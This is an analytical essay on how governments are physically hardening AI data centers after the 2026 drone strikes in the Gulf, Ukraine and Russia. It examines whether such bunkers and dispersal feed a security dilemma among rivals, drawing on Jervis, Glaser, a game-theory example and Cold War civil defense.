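# The security dilemma in hardening AI compute

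## What hardening AI compute means and why states have begun to do it

AI compute is the specialized chips on which developers train and run AI models, along with the data centers and power that serve them. Hardening it means taking any measure that helps this equipment, or the models stored on it, survive an attack. Such measures include putting a data center underground, surrounding it with air defenses, spreading it over several sites, and keeping spare copies. In 2026 drones struck data centers in the Persian Gulf, Ukraine and Russia, and governments there began to plan this kind of protection.

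Iranian drones damaged data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and Emirati officials are now considering whether to build part of a very large AI campus underground. China took no part in the attack, but the campus will run on American chips, and the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China to get them. If they build underground, Chinese officials will have to decide whether the Emirates and their American partners simply want shelter from Iranian drones or also want to make sure that nobody could stop them if they pulled far ahead in AI, and the tunnels would look much the same in either case.

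Burying an AI compute site could change what Chinese officials believe about the builders' aims. It could also put out of reach a site that China might once have sabotaged or bombed, and China would lose the same leverage whether the builders were frightened or ambitious. Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for situations in which one state's steps toward safety leave others less safe.

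### Compute, weights and the idea of a decisive lead

Training creates or improves a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model, also called inference, uses those weights to answer questions or carry out tasks. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough chips can run the model.

Training a model and running it place different demands on a data center. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, explains that training needs huge clusters of chips, often with gigawatts of power, but that developers can put those clusters almost anywhere. Running a model works better close to its users, because distance adds delay. An attack on a training cluster postpones the next model, while an attack on the machines that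 run models interrupts services people are using that day. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a single drive, whereas the building that houses it may cost billions and take years to replace.

It can be hard to tell from the outside what a data center is used for. Connor Martin writes in *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that some data centers host everyday cloud services, some exist purely for AI, and some do both.

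Protected compute worries rivals partly because some governments and analysts expect a lead in AI to bring a decisive advantage, meaning one large enough that its holder could impose its will on rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. They reason that if AI models do much of the work of improving AI models, the developer with the most compute improves fastest, and a lead of a few months widens instead of closing as it once would have. The leader could use its better models to design weapons, break into enemy networks, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear state relies on for retaliation. The proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, is based on this possibility.

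Skeptics doubt several steps in that argument. Rivals can copy published methods or steal weights, so leads may stay short. States still have to manufacture and test new weapons, and better software can speed up that work only so much. A nuclear-armed state also needs only a few surviving warheads to make coercing it very dangerous. The two camps disagree mostly about whether a leader could turn a lead in AI into military power faster than others could catch up or take countermeasures. No state has yet tried, so neither view has been directly tested.

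A government can protect its compute without settling whether AI will give anyone a decisive advantage. The Brookings paper warns that losing access to a frontier facility could quickly become a strategic disadvantage. That is a much weaker claim than that someone will dictate terms to a nuclear power. *Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Russia's first federal AI law, in force since September 1, 2026, makes "sovereign AI" a national goal. Still, an observer who expects a decisive advantage has more reason to be alarmed by a bunker than one who expects ordinary competition.

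### The forms of hardening

Data centers are easy targets because, according to Martin, they are large, fixed in place and made up of systems that depend on one another. Brookings notes that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, so an attacker doesn't need to reach the chips. Each form of hardening addresses some of these vulnerabilities.

| Measure | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
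|---|---|---|
| Burial in a mine, mountain or bunker | Drones and most missiles | Entrances, power lines and cooling equipment at the surface; heavy penetrating bombs |
| Blast-resistant construction | Near misses, fragments, small warheads | Direct hits by large warheads; equipment outside the walls |
| Air defense, jamming and netting | Drones and, with the right interceptors, missiles | Swarms large enough to exhaust the defense; sabotage on the ground |
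| Dispersal over several sites | Loss of everything in one attack | Each single site; the cables between sites |
| Camouflage | Detection and aiming from the air | A site whose coordinates the enemy already has |
| Backup power and cooling | Attacks on the grid or on outdoor machinery | The server halls |
| Weight backups | Permanent loss of a trained model | The chips needed to run it; theft of the extra copy |
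| AI civil defense | Harm to people and services from AI-enabled attacks or AI accidents | The data centers |

The measures differ in what they preserve. Burial and air defense keep a cluster working through an attack, so training can continue. A weight backup, which is a protected spare copy of the model, preserves only the result of past training. An owner who lost every chip would not have to repeat that training, but could not use the model without new chips or spares stored with the backup. AI civil defense protects society rather than compute, through measures such as repairing vulnerable software, giving hospitals and banks a way to operate when their networks fail, and stocking protective equipment against an engineered disease.

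No physical measure offers complete protection. Brookings judges that reinforced buildings, underground facilities, jamming and air defenses may not reliably stop sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones, or attacks on the power supply outside the site.

### Iran's strikes on the Gulf and the Emirati redesign

Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Egypt Independent (2026) that data center protection had largely focused on cyberattacks, with little attention to drones or missiles. That changed with the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026.

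On March 1, Iranian drones damaged two facilities in the Emirates and one in Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and the fire suppression systems then soaked some of the equipment. According to Martin, AWS concluded in September that it could not restore the data that customers had kept only at two of these sites. Most customers were working again by then because they had backups or could copy data elsewhere.

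Iran and outside observers have given several reasons for the strikes. Brookings reports that Iranian state media claimed the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry* reports a broader justification, American support for the Gulf's AI sector. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* describes the wider Iranian campaign against the Gulf monarchies as an effort to push Washington toward a ceasefire. Only the second reason treats the AI industry itself as the offense, and it is much weaker than a claim that someone in the Gulf was about to win an AI race.

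In April Iran's armed forces threatened a more ambitious target, Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Emirates' planned AI campus. They released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location, near an air base that hosts American troops, had not been public. The whole campus is meant to reach 5 gigawatts, which would make it one of the largest AI data center projects outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the Emirati national security adviser, leads the work with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

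By September the UAE had revised its plan to put the whole project on one 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four of the six people familiar with the project whom Reuters cited said it would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, would still be built at the original site with some protection against air attack, and the later phases would be built elsewhere.

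Officials were also considering building some facilities underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The designers were already incorporating jamming equipment and drone and missile interceptors, and would probably add blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and schedule.

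The reasons in the Reuters report are defensive and commercial. Emirati officials started their review soon after Iran began firing on Gulf states. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called hardening "vitally necessary" and said that every country in the region would look for ways to reduce the risk and reassure investors. The builders have said little. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review, and the Emirati technology ministry did not respond. Without an official account of the redesign's purpose, foreign governments have to infer it from leaks and construction activity.

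Iran would lose leverage from the redesign. It has used the vulnerability of Gulf data centers to apply pressure, and as late as October its security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would become targets if fighting resumed. Splitting the campus into many pieces, some inside mountains, would weaken that threat even if Iranian leaders were sure that the Emirates wanted only safety.

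### The exchange of strikes between Russia and Ukraine

Russia was tightening protection before Ukraine's large attacks on its data centers. In late August 2026 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it, including against drones. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*, reports that the rules were also affecting data centers and that some operators had begun to strengthen defenses around outdoor equipment.

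In mid-September Russia stepped up its own strikes on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the fighting, saw this as a search for "alternative defeat mechanisms" after battlefield setbacks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). On September 25 Russian forces hit an office building in Kyiv that houses a Datagroup data center, and the next day they hit a Cosmonova data center.

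According to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026), Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites, but Cosmonova had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit what AWS customers found in the Gulf, that having a second location can matter more than physically reinforcing the first.

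Russia's Defense Ministry said the centers processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. On September 27, it announced strikes on two more in Kyiv, run by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, which it said had supplied the Ukrainian military with high-speed internet (Xinhua, *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military*, 2026). Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said the military leadership had already discussed how to protect data centers. He mentioned direct protection and "unconventional solutions" but did not describe them.

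In October, Ukraine struck three of the six data centers run by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in less than a week. Kyiv called the strikes a response to the Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. Drones halted a data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on October 8. A second attack knocked out several modules at Kaluga, which Yandex had called its most powerful data center in Russia (The Insider, *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*, 2026). A third site, near Vladimir, went fully offline on October 11 (Benson, *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, 2026).

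The damage caused failures in payments, email and news sites, taxi services as far away as Kazakhstan, and apps that people with diabetes use to monitor their glucose, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). The three sites also held Yandex's three supercomputers, which the company uses for work that includes training AI models. Martin notes that these machines run on Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

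Further strikes hit a Sberbank data center under construction in the Saratov region and a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte. By October 23 the attacks had reached five regions, and experts told Euronews that restoration could take months or years (*Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities*, 2026). Trapnell cites an estimate that the facilities affected in October made up about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity.

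### Russia's plans for camouflage and bunkers

The Russian government's response came within weeks. On October 25 the newspaper Kommersant reported that the Ministry of Digital Development had approved recommendations for protecting data centers against drones. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) summarizes the document. It sorts critical data centers into three categories by what would happen if an attack succeeded:

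- K1, strategic facilities whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour;
- K2, facilities that support important economic or social systems in a region or an industry;
- K3, corporate facilities whose failure would mainly hurt the company.

Russia's Digital Development Ministry has recommended that operators of existing data centers make them less visible from the air and build layered defenses around them. It recommends putting strategic sites still under construction underground or in bunkers, with protection for the cooling and power supply as well as the server halls. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) reports that the recommendations combine physical reinforcement with electronic warfare equipment and apply regardless of who owns the site. Some operators had already put up anti-drone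 netting.

The categories are useful evidence of the program's purpose. The ministry ranks sites by how much an outage would harm government, the economy or a company. As reported, the scheme has no category for training AI models, and a tax database could qualify for a bunker ahead of a supercomputer. A program meant to protect a bid for AI dominance would presumably rank sites by chips and electrical power. But an outside government would have to trust the document, and a bunker built for tax records could later house something else.

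Other Russian plans would also harden data centers, though protection is not their only purpose. Rostelecom, the country's largest internet provider, intends to build underground data centers and has discussed a joint one with the mining company Nornickel, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, has proposed former coal mines as sites. The governor of Kemerovo, a Siberian coal region, argues that mines would provide natural cooling as well as shelter, although one analyst expects data centers in mines to cost two to five times as much as surface buildings.

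Putin has also ordered plans for new data centers in the coal regions of Kemerovo and Yakutia. Safety from drones is probably only part of the reason. The order came out of a trip to Vladivostok in September, before the Yandex strikes, although Trapnell presents it as following the Ukrainian attacks. The two regions also have the electricity and land that Moscow lacks.

In early November, Putin said that Russian companies could also use data centers abroad (Hale, 2026, *Putin says Russian companies can now use foreign data centers*). Shadayev prefers the mines, saying, "It's clear that they need to dig in." Storing data in another country would protect it from Ukrainian drones but place it under a foreign government's laws, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of sovereign AI.

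### How other governments have read these measures

The Reuters report on the Emirates, the accounts of the Russian recommendations in The Insider and Meduza, and Trapnell's article on the coal regions quote no foreign government describing the protection as preparation for an AI race. The lack of such quotes is weak evidence of how rivals think, because governments seldom publish their intelligence judgments and reporters covering a bombing ask about damage, outages and cost.

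Observers also had little reason to suspect a hidden motive. Russia and the Emirates were protecting data centers against enemies who had already hit some and threatened to hit more. Such attacks would give even a state with no ambitions in AI an obvious reason to protect its data centers.

Russia is also far from the frontier, so the United States and China have little reason to fear that a Russian bunker hides a program that could win the global AI race. Martin expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on that race and cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that puts Russia as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, conceded in July that Russia "cannot compete with the leading American language models."

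The Emirati campus fits this description less well. The sites that Iran damaged were commercial cloud facilities, and Stargate UAE was still under construction, with its first 200 megawatts due in 2026. But Brookings says the planned Gulf clusters could hold some of America's important strategic assets. If the campus reaches its full 5 gigawatts, the Emirates and their American partners will have large amounts of advanced AI compute in protected sites, and by then the Iranian threat that justified the protection may have faded.

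## The security dilemma and how a defensive step can look offensive

Foreign officials who watch the Emirates move servers into a mountain face what the political scientist John Herz called the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that because no authority stands above states to protect them, each state has to worry that others will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power. Its neighbors then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, and their preparations seem to confirm the first state's worries. This cycle can start even if no state wants to conquer another.

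The British historian Herbert Butterfield explained in *History and Human Relations* (1951) why people caught in the cycle often fail to notice it. Leaders feel their own fear vividly but cannot feel the other side's. Because they know they mean no harm and think this is obvious, they see no reason for the other side to be nervous. When it arms anyway, they conclude that it must have hostile intentions.

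The American political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea into a theory in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He observed that private individuals can usually protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows, which worries only burglars. Governments have fewer such options. Before the First World War, Britain depended on imports and needed a navy strong enough to keep its sea lanes open, but a navy that strong could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. It would have had that ability even if German officials had fully trusted what the British said.

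Jervis also found a clear case of the blindness Butterfield described. At a Senate hearing in 1949, Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether the NATO treaty should worry any country that was not planning aggression. Acheson said it should not, and quoted the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Officials who reason this way will take every objection as evidence of planned aggression. The owner of a bunkered data center could likewise argue that only someone planning to attack it has cause to complain.

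### When the dilemma is mild and when it is severe

The security dilemma badly damages relations between some states and hardly affects others. Jervis attributed much of the difference to two variables, the offense-defense balance and whether defensive weapons and policies can be distinguished from offensive ones.

The offense-defense balance describes whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory or to defend one's own. It depends partly on how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If fifty cents is enough, each response to a buildup can be smaller than the last, and the arms race dies down. The balance also depends on how much a state gains by striking first. If the advantage is large, a crisis can push even peaceful governments into war.

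Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can matter as much as the balance itself. In 1914 most European leaders expected the attacker to win quickly, so they hurried to mobilize. But trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead, and that each country could have done so without giving the others more reason to strike.

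Nobody can defend a city against a large nuclear attack, but a state can have forces that would survive one and could retaliate, which is called second-strike capability. Jervis treats this capability as equivalent to a defensive advantage, because both sides can have it at once and neither then gains by striking first.

Distinguishability is how well an observer can tell a defensive measure or posture from an offensive one. If observers can tell the difference, peaceful states can buy defensive arms and recognize each other by them, while an aggressor has to buy offensive arms, which gives its neighbors some warning. Fortifications are the usual example, since a fort cannot occupy enemy territory. Another is Russia's choice of a wider railway gauge than its neighbors used, which would have complicated supply for an invader and for Russia's own army in an invasion of a neighbor.

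Combining the two variables gives Jervis four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell defensive from offensive postures** | The most dangerous world. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists, but states can usually find compatible ways to be safe. Most of history looks like this. |
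| **Observers can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can arm without alarming others, but aggression may still pay. An example would be two powers relying on missile submarines that each could find and sink. | The safest world. An example would be two powers relying on missile submarines that neither could find. |

Hardening makes a data center more difficult to destroy, which shifts the balance toward defense at that site. That alone should reassure everyone, but the owner might use a model trained there to break into foreign networks or design weapons, and hardening doesn't protect anyone else from those uses. Offense could therefore have the advantage everywhere the models can reach, even if the data center itself favors defense.

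Defensive steps are also hard to distinguish from offensive ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are almost impossible to tell apart and both are spread throughout the economy. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell them apart would also learn commercial and military secrets. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, hardened AI compute belongs in the top row of the table, and which column it belongs in depends on what powerful models turn out to be able to do.

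### Two models of what firmness does

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of how wars start. In the deterrence model, war comes when an aggressor doubts that its opponents will resist, so concessions encourage the aggressor and firmness stops it. In the spiral model, war comes when states that mainly want safety frighten each other. Each side sees the other's firmness as a threat and responds with firmness of its own.

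A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes the models as "similar in kind and opposite in substance." In both, leaders wrongly believe their policy will make the other side comply. An appeaser expects concessions to satisfy an aggressor who wants more. In a spiral, leaders expect threats to quiet a state that is hostile because it is afraid. A government therefore needs to know what sort of rival it faces before it can tell whether a show of strength will help.

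A state can misjudge whether a rival is aggressive or insecure. British leaders in the 1930s were inclined to treat Hitler as the leader of an insecure country with limited grievances because of how they understood the First World War. Jervis says this policy "helped destroy Europe." He thinks the French may have made the opposite mistake in the 1920s, when their demand for a very high level of security may have fed hostility with Germany.

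The political scientist Charles Glaser set out the assumptions behind the deterrence model in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992). People who use the model assume that the adversary is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, and takes concessions as weakness. They also assume that backing down on one issue damages credibility on others, and that the adversary already knows the defender is peaceful. That last assumption matters a great deal for bunkers. If Chinese leaders were certain that an American-backed data center served only peaceful ends, burying it could hardly make them suspicious, and they would object only because they wanted to be able to destroy it. But if they are uncertain about its purpose, burying it may make them more suspicious.

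Glaser also argued that the two models leave out states that are both greedy and insecure. Such a state would exploit weakness, but it would also become more dangerous if others frightened it. In *Fear Factor* (2024), he applied the distinction to China and Russia. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but the remedy for an insecure one is less simple. A government unsure which kind of state it faces may want protection that stops an attack while frightening the other side as little as possible.

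Not every spiral involves a misunderstanding, however. Lecture notes for another course on MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "spiral model" only for conflicts fed by misperception, and treat those that grow out of real competition for security separately. China's loss of leverage over a buried Emirati campus would be a case of real competition.

### A worked example of the two effects

A small calculation can separate hardening's effect on a rival's beliefs from its effect on the rival's options. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured such values for AI.

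Suppose an observer and a builder each decide whether to race for dominance in AI or restrain themselves. The observer's payoffs are as follows.

| | Builder restrains | Builder races |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Observer races** | 3 | 2 |

This ranking of outcomes matches the one Jervis takes from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters eat best if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. Likewise, both states do best under mutual restraint, but a state that restrains itself alone gets its worst result.

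Governments have reasoned in a similar way. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so the memorandum favored building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

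Let *p* be the observer's estimate of the chance that the builder restrains. Restraint is worth 4*p* to the observer, because it earns 4 if the builder restrains and nothing otherwise. Racing earns 3 if the builder restrains and 2 otherwise, so it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better only if *p* is greater than 2/3. An observer that starts at 75 percent restrains, because restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.75.

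Now the builder puts its data centers underground. Suppose a racing builder would do this with probability 0.9, and a defensive builder with probability 0.5. Out of 10,000 builders, the observer expects 7,500 to be defensive and 2,500 to be racing. Of these, 3,750 defensive builders and 2,250 racing ones would harden, so 62.5 percent of the builders that harden are defensive. That is below two thirds, so the observer races, even though it still thinks the builder is probably defensive.

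The size of this change in belief, which is the inference about intent, depends on how much more likely a racing state is to harden than a defensive one. If defensive builders would harden with probability 0.85, perhaps because drones threaten everyone's data centers, the estimate falls only to about 74 percent and the observer continues to show restraint. With these payoffs, and with racing builders still hardening with probability 0.9, the observer shows restraint as long as more than 60 percent of defensive builders would harden. The drone strikes of 2026 probably raised that share.

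Jervis observed that states often cannot tell another state's motives from its military forces, and so tend to assume the worst. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser replies that this is bad logic, because an observer that has learned nothing new has no reason to change its estimate. If racing and defensive builders were equally likely to harden, the observer in the example should keep its estimate at 75 percent.

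Hardening can also make the observer race without changing its beliefs. The payoff of 0 for restraining against a racer might reflect the observer's ability to limit the damage if it discovers the race late, by threatening or sabotaging the builder's data centers. The observer loses this option if the builder buries them too deep to reach. Suppose the payoff then falls from 0 to −2. Restraint is now worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which beats racing only if *p* is greater than 80 percent. The observer still puts *p* at 75 percent, so it races.

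With this loss of leverage, reassurance could still help, but it would have to raise the observer's confidence above 80 percent, where two thirds used to be enough. The two effects can also combine. When almost all defensive builders harden, the observer's confidence drops only to 74 percent, but that is now too low, though it would have been enough under the old payoffs. Hardening can therefore lead a rival to race even when it reveals almost nothing about the builder's intentions.

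This result depends on the assumption that hardening hurts a restrained observer more than a racing one. If hardening cut both of the observer's payoffs against a racing builder by 2, the threshold would stay at two thirds. The assumption is plausible because an observer with its own advanced models has other ways to resist and depends less on being able to bomb the builder's compute. But a state too poor or too far behind to race effectively would lose leverage and gain nothing by racing. It might look for allies or attack before the builder finished the bunker.

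By the same arithmetic, a bunker that makes the observer readier to race could make its owner less so. The builder also fears restraining itself while the other side races. If protection raised its payoff in that case from 0 to 1, restraint would be its better choice whenever it thought the observer more likely than not to do the same, instead of only when it was at least two thirds confident. Jervis makes this point about states in general, arguing that those a surprise attack cannot destroy have more time and can be more trusting.

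A belief in decisive advantage would change the problem more drastically. If it made racing alone worth 5 to the observer, racing would be better than restraint whatever the builder did. This would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Jervis notes that the only rational choice in a single round of that game is to defect. If governments see the AI race this way, convincing them that a data center is defensive will not by itself stop them from racing.

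### Why a shield is not defensive in itself

Even forts, which are about as defensive as military equipment gets, can help a country attack its neighbors. Hitler built a line of them on Germany's western border. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once they were finished, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France could not enter German territory and would change their foreign policies. France had promised to protect allies in the east, and it could do that only by attacking Germany from the west. The forts would therefore make it harder for France to help if the German army invaded Czechoslovakia or Poland.

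Jervis also cites Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles could only shoot at planes that came within range, but Egyptian troops could not have attacked without them. In both cases, whether the defense supported an attack depended on what it protected and what it allowed its owner to do.

Imagine a single bunker inside a mountain. The tunnel, the blast doors and the power supply stay the same, and only the contents change.

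Suppose first that the owner uses it to shelter civilians. Nobody could reasonably object if the threat were drones or conventional bombers. But peace between two nuclear powers rests partly on each side's ability to punish the other, and a state that could shelter most of its people would have less to fear from retaliation. Strategists use the term "damage limitation" for reducing what a state would suffer in a war, which can also make war look more acceptable to that state. Jervis therefore counts passive defense of cities as predominantly offensive between nuclear powers. A shelter for a few thousand people would change very little in a nuclear war, though a program that could protect a hundred million might change a great deal.

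A bunker looks more threatening to the untrained eye when it holds nuclear missiles for retaliation, but it may be less threatening. The missiles would survive an attack, so their owner would not have to launch them at the first alarm. Jervis calls hardening missile sites purely defensive because it does not make a first strike easier. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both sides would be better off if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles. This conclusion may not hold if the missiles are accurate and carry several independently aimed warheads. They could then destroy an enemy's missiles on the ground, and the bunker would be protecting a force that could attack as well as retaliate.

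A retaliatory missile deters while sitting in its silo, but a weapons laboratory affects the military balance only when its work succeeds. Until then, a rival may hope to stop the work by sabotage or bombing. Putting the laboratory in a bunker removes that option just when the rival values it most. The rival loses the option even if the owner's motives are defensive, as they may be when a weak state trying to build its first deterrent protects the work from a stronger enemy.

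Outsiders would find an AI training cluster the hardest to judge. If the owner trains models that read medical scans or predict electricity demand, the bunker protects something like a factory. If the owner uses models to build better models in pursuit of a decisive advantage, it protects something closer to the weapons laboratory, and the loss of time could be more serious because a small lead might grow. The owner could switch between these uses without adding any machines, whereas turning a civilian shelter into a missile base would take construction and deliveries that a satellite might spot.

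The chips could also switch from training models to running them, perhaps to defend the country's networks during a war. A rival with no plans to attack would have less reason to fear that use, but it might have trouble confirming that the chips were being used that way.

Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that most measures that protect AI in an attack provide little offensive military power. This is a strong point in favor of hardening, and it holds for the tunnel in every version of the thought experiment. But a rival may care less about the tunnel's offensive power than about what the tunnel keeps it from reaching. Mueller also notes that a state can reassure others by staying vulnerable to punishment, and that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." He adds that leaving American AI vulnerable enough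 to reassure others would be difficult because of its size, its redundancy and the number of private companies that own it.

### Objections to the theory

Critics have long argued that nobody can sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said at the disarmament talks between the world wars that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at." Tanks carried the German army through the Ardennes in 1940, but French tanks could have cut that army off if they had been properly held in reserve. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that even if the line is blurred, many cases fall clearly on one side or the other. Jervis agrees and suggests asking whether a weapon is more useful for attack or defense, without expecting it to be purely one or the other.

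Sean Lynn-Jones responded to this complaint and others in *Offense-Defense Theory and Its Critics* (1995). He argued that the theory does not depend on labeling individual weapons, because analysts can ask whether the available technology as a whole makes attacking easier or harder relative to defending. That is a good defense of the offense-defense balance but a weaker defense of distinguishability, since a government looking at a particular site still has to decide what the site is for.

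The worked example suggests that an observer can avoid part of the difficulty by estimating how much more often a racing state would build a bunker than a defensive state would, without classifying the bunker itself as offensive or defensive. This estimate is still hard to make. Two analysts could easily disagree about whether the probability of a defensive state building one is 0.5 or 0.85, and that difference is enough to reverse the decision.

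Randall Schweller raised a more basic objection in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias: What Security Dilemma?* (1996). He argued that if every state wanted only to be safe, and all of them knew it, none would have any reason to arm. States arm because some of them really are predators. Where a predator exists, its neighbors' fear is justified, and Schweller holds that there is no security dilemma. Theorists who look for misunderstandings are therefore likely to underrate aggression.

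Hitler's Germany is strong evidence for Schweller, but 1914 is harder to classify. As Glaser notes, showing that German leaders wanted to expand does not refute the spiral model unless a critic also shows that insecurity was not the cause. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser's 1997 restatement, gives the more general answer that uncertainty about motives is enough to create the dilemma. States may worry that another state is a predator even when it is not, and no government can promise what its successors will want.

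Glaser adds that even certainty about a rival's peaceful aims might not end the problem. A state that wants only safety may still attack out of fear, so its neighbors would also need to know that it was not afraid of them. He also describes how a democracy in particular may assume that its open politics make its peaceful aims obvious, arm without much restraint, and then treat an unconvinced adversary's response as proof of greed.

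Schweller's argument weakens the case against hardening most when the observer is a predator, because a predator's suspicions matter less and the bunker is largely meant to take away its leverage. An Emirati official could reasonably call Iran a predator. It is harder to say this of China, which has not attacked a Gulf data center and might want the ability to stop an American-backed AI program only as insurance.

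*Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato, 2026) criticizes the theory from the opposite direction, arguing that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. If so, Jervis's safer worlds would ease the dilemma much less than he hoped. The United States and China would compete over protected compute even if each could see that the other's bunkers were defensive, because losing leverage would matter more to them than anything they inferred about intent.

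The interwar years fit poorly with the strongest version of this view. Britain and France expected defense to dominate, as it had on the Western Front, and Jervis argues that this belief let them adopt a more relaxed military posture than the European powers had before 1914. A Germany content with its borders could have been safe alongside them, but Hitler's Germany used the time to work out how to break through a defensive line.

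## How Cold War civil defense was read by the other side

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both planned to protect civilians from nuclear attack by sheltering them or moving them out of cities. Although shelters cannot hurt anyone, some American officials and writers thought the Soviet program was part of a plan to fight and win a nuclear war. Soviet intelligence officers watched American civil defense for signs that an attack was coming.

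### How shelters could weaken deterrence

By the mid-1960s each superpower could destroy the other's cities. Civil defense was meant to limit the damage, and could make leaders less afraid of nuclear war. A government that expected 10 million deaths instead of 100 million might push harder in a crisis over Berlin, or even attack first.

Evacuation also takes time, which could give the other side a reason to strike early. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense*, a 1984 paper in favor of shelters, describes its opponents' fear that a government might hurry to fire its missiles before the other side finished protecting itself. American analysts calculated in 1978 that a strike halfway through a Soviet evacuation would kill 30 million more people than a strike after it was complete, so an American president would lose leverage every day that an evacuation continued.

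American officials never agreed on whether leaders would reason this way. The summary attached to *PRC Meeting on Civil Defense*, a 1978 memo by Samuel Huntington of President Jimmy Carter's National Security Council staff, describes the disagreement. Some analysts thought that governments counted likely survivors when they weighed risks, so a gap in civil defense could embolden Soviet leaders and unnerve American ones. Others replied that a nuclear war would destroy so much that leaders would hardly consider shelters, and that civil defense had not influenced decisions in past crises.

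A third group worried that leaders might overrate their shelters, since false confidence could be as dangerous as real protection. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, said in 1977 that Soviet preparations could mislead Soviet leaders into thinking their country could survive a nuclear war, according to *Soviet defence build-up 'may mislead leaders'*, a report by the New Zealand news agency NZPA.

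### Kennedy's fallout shelters

In May 1961, President John F. Kennedy described civil defense as insurance against an enemy's miscalculation. In a July speech on the Berlin crisis, he asked Congress for $207 million to find and mark fallout shelters in existing buildings and stock them with food and water. Such shelters keep out radioactive dust but offer little protection from blast, so they would mostly have saved people who lived some distance from the targets. Kennedy also called for a larger army in the speech, and a suspicious listener in Moscow could have taken the two requests together as preparation to fight over Berlin.

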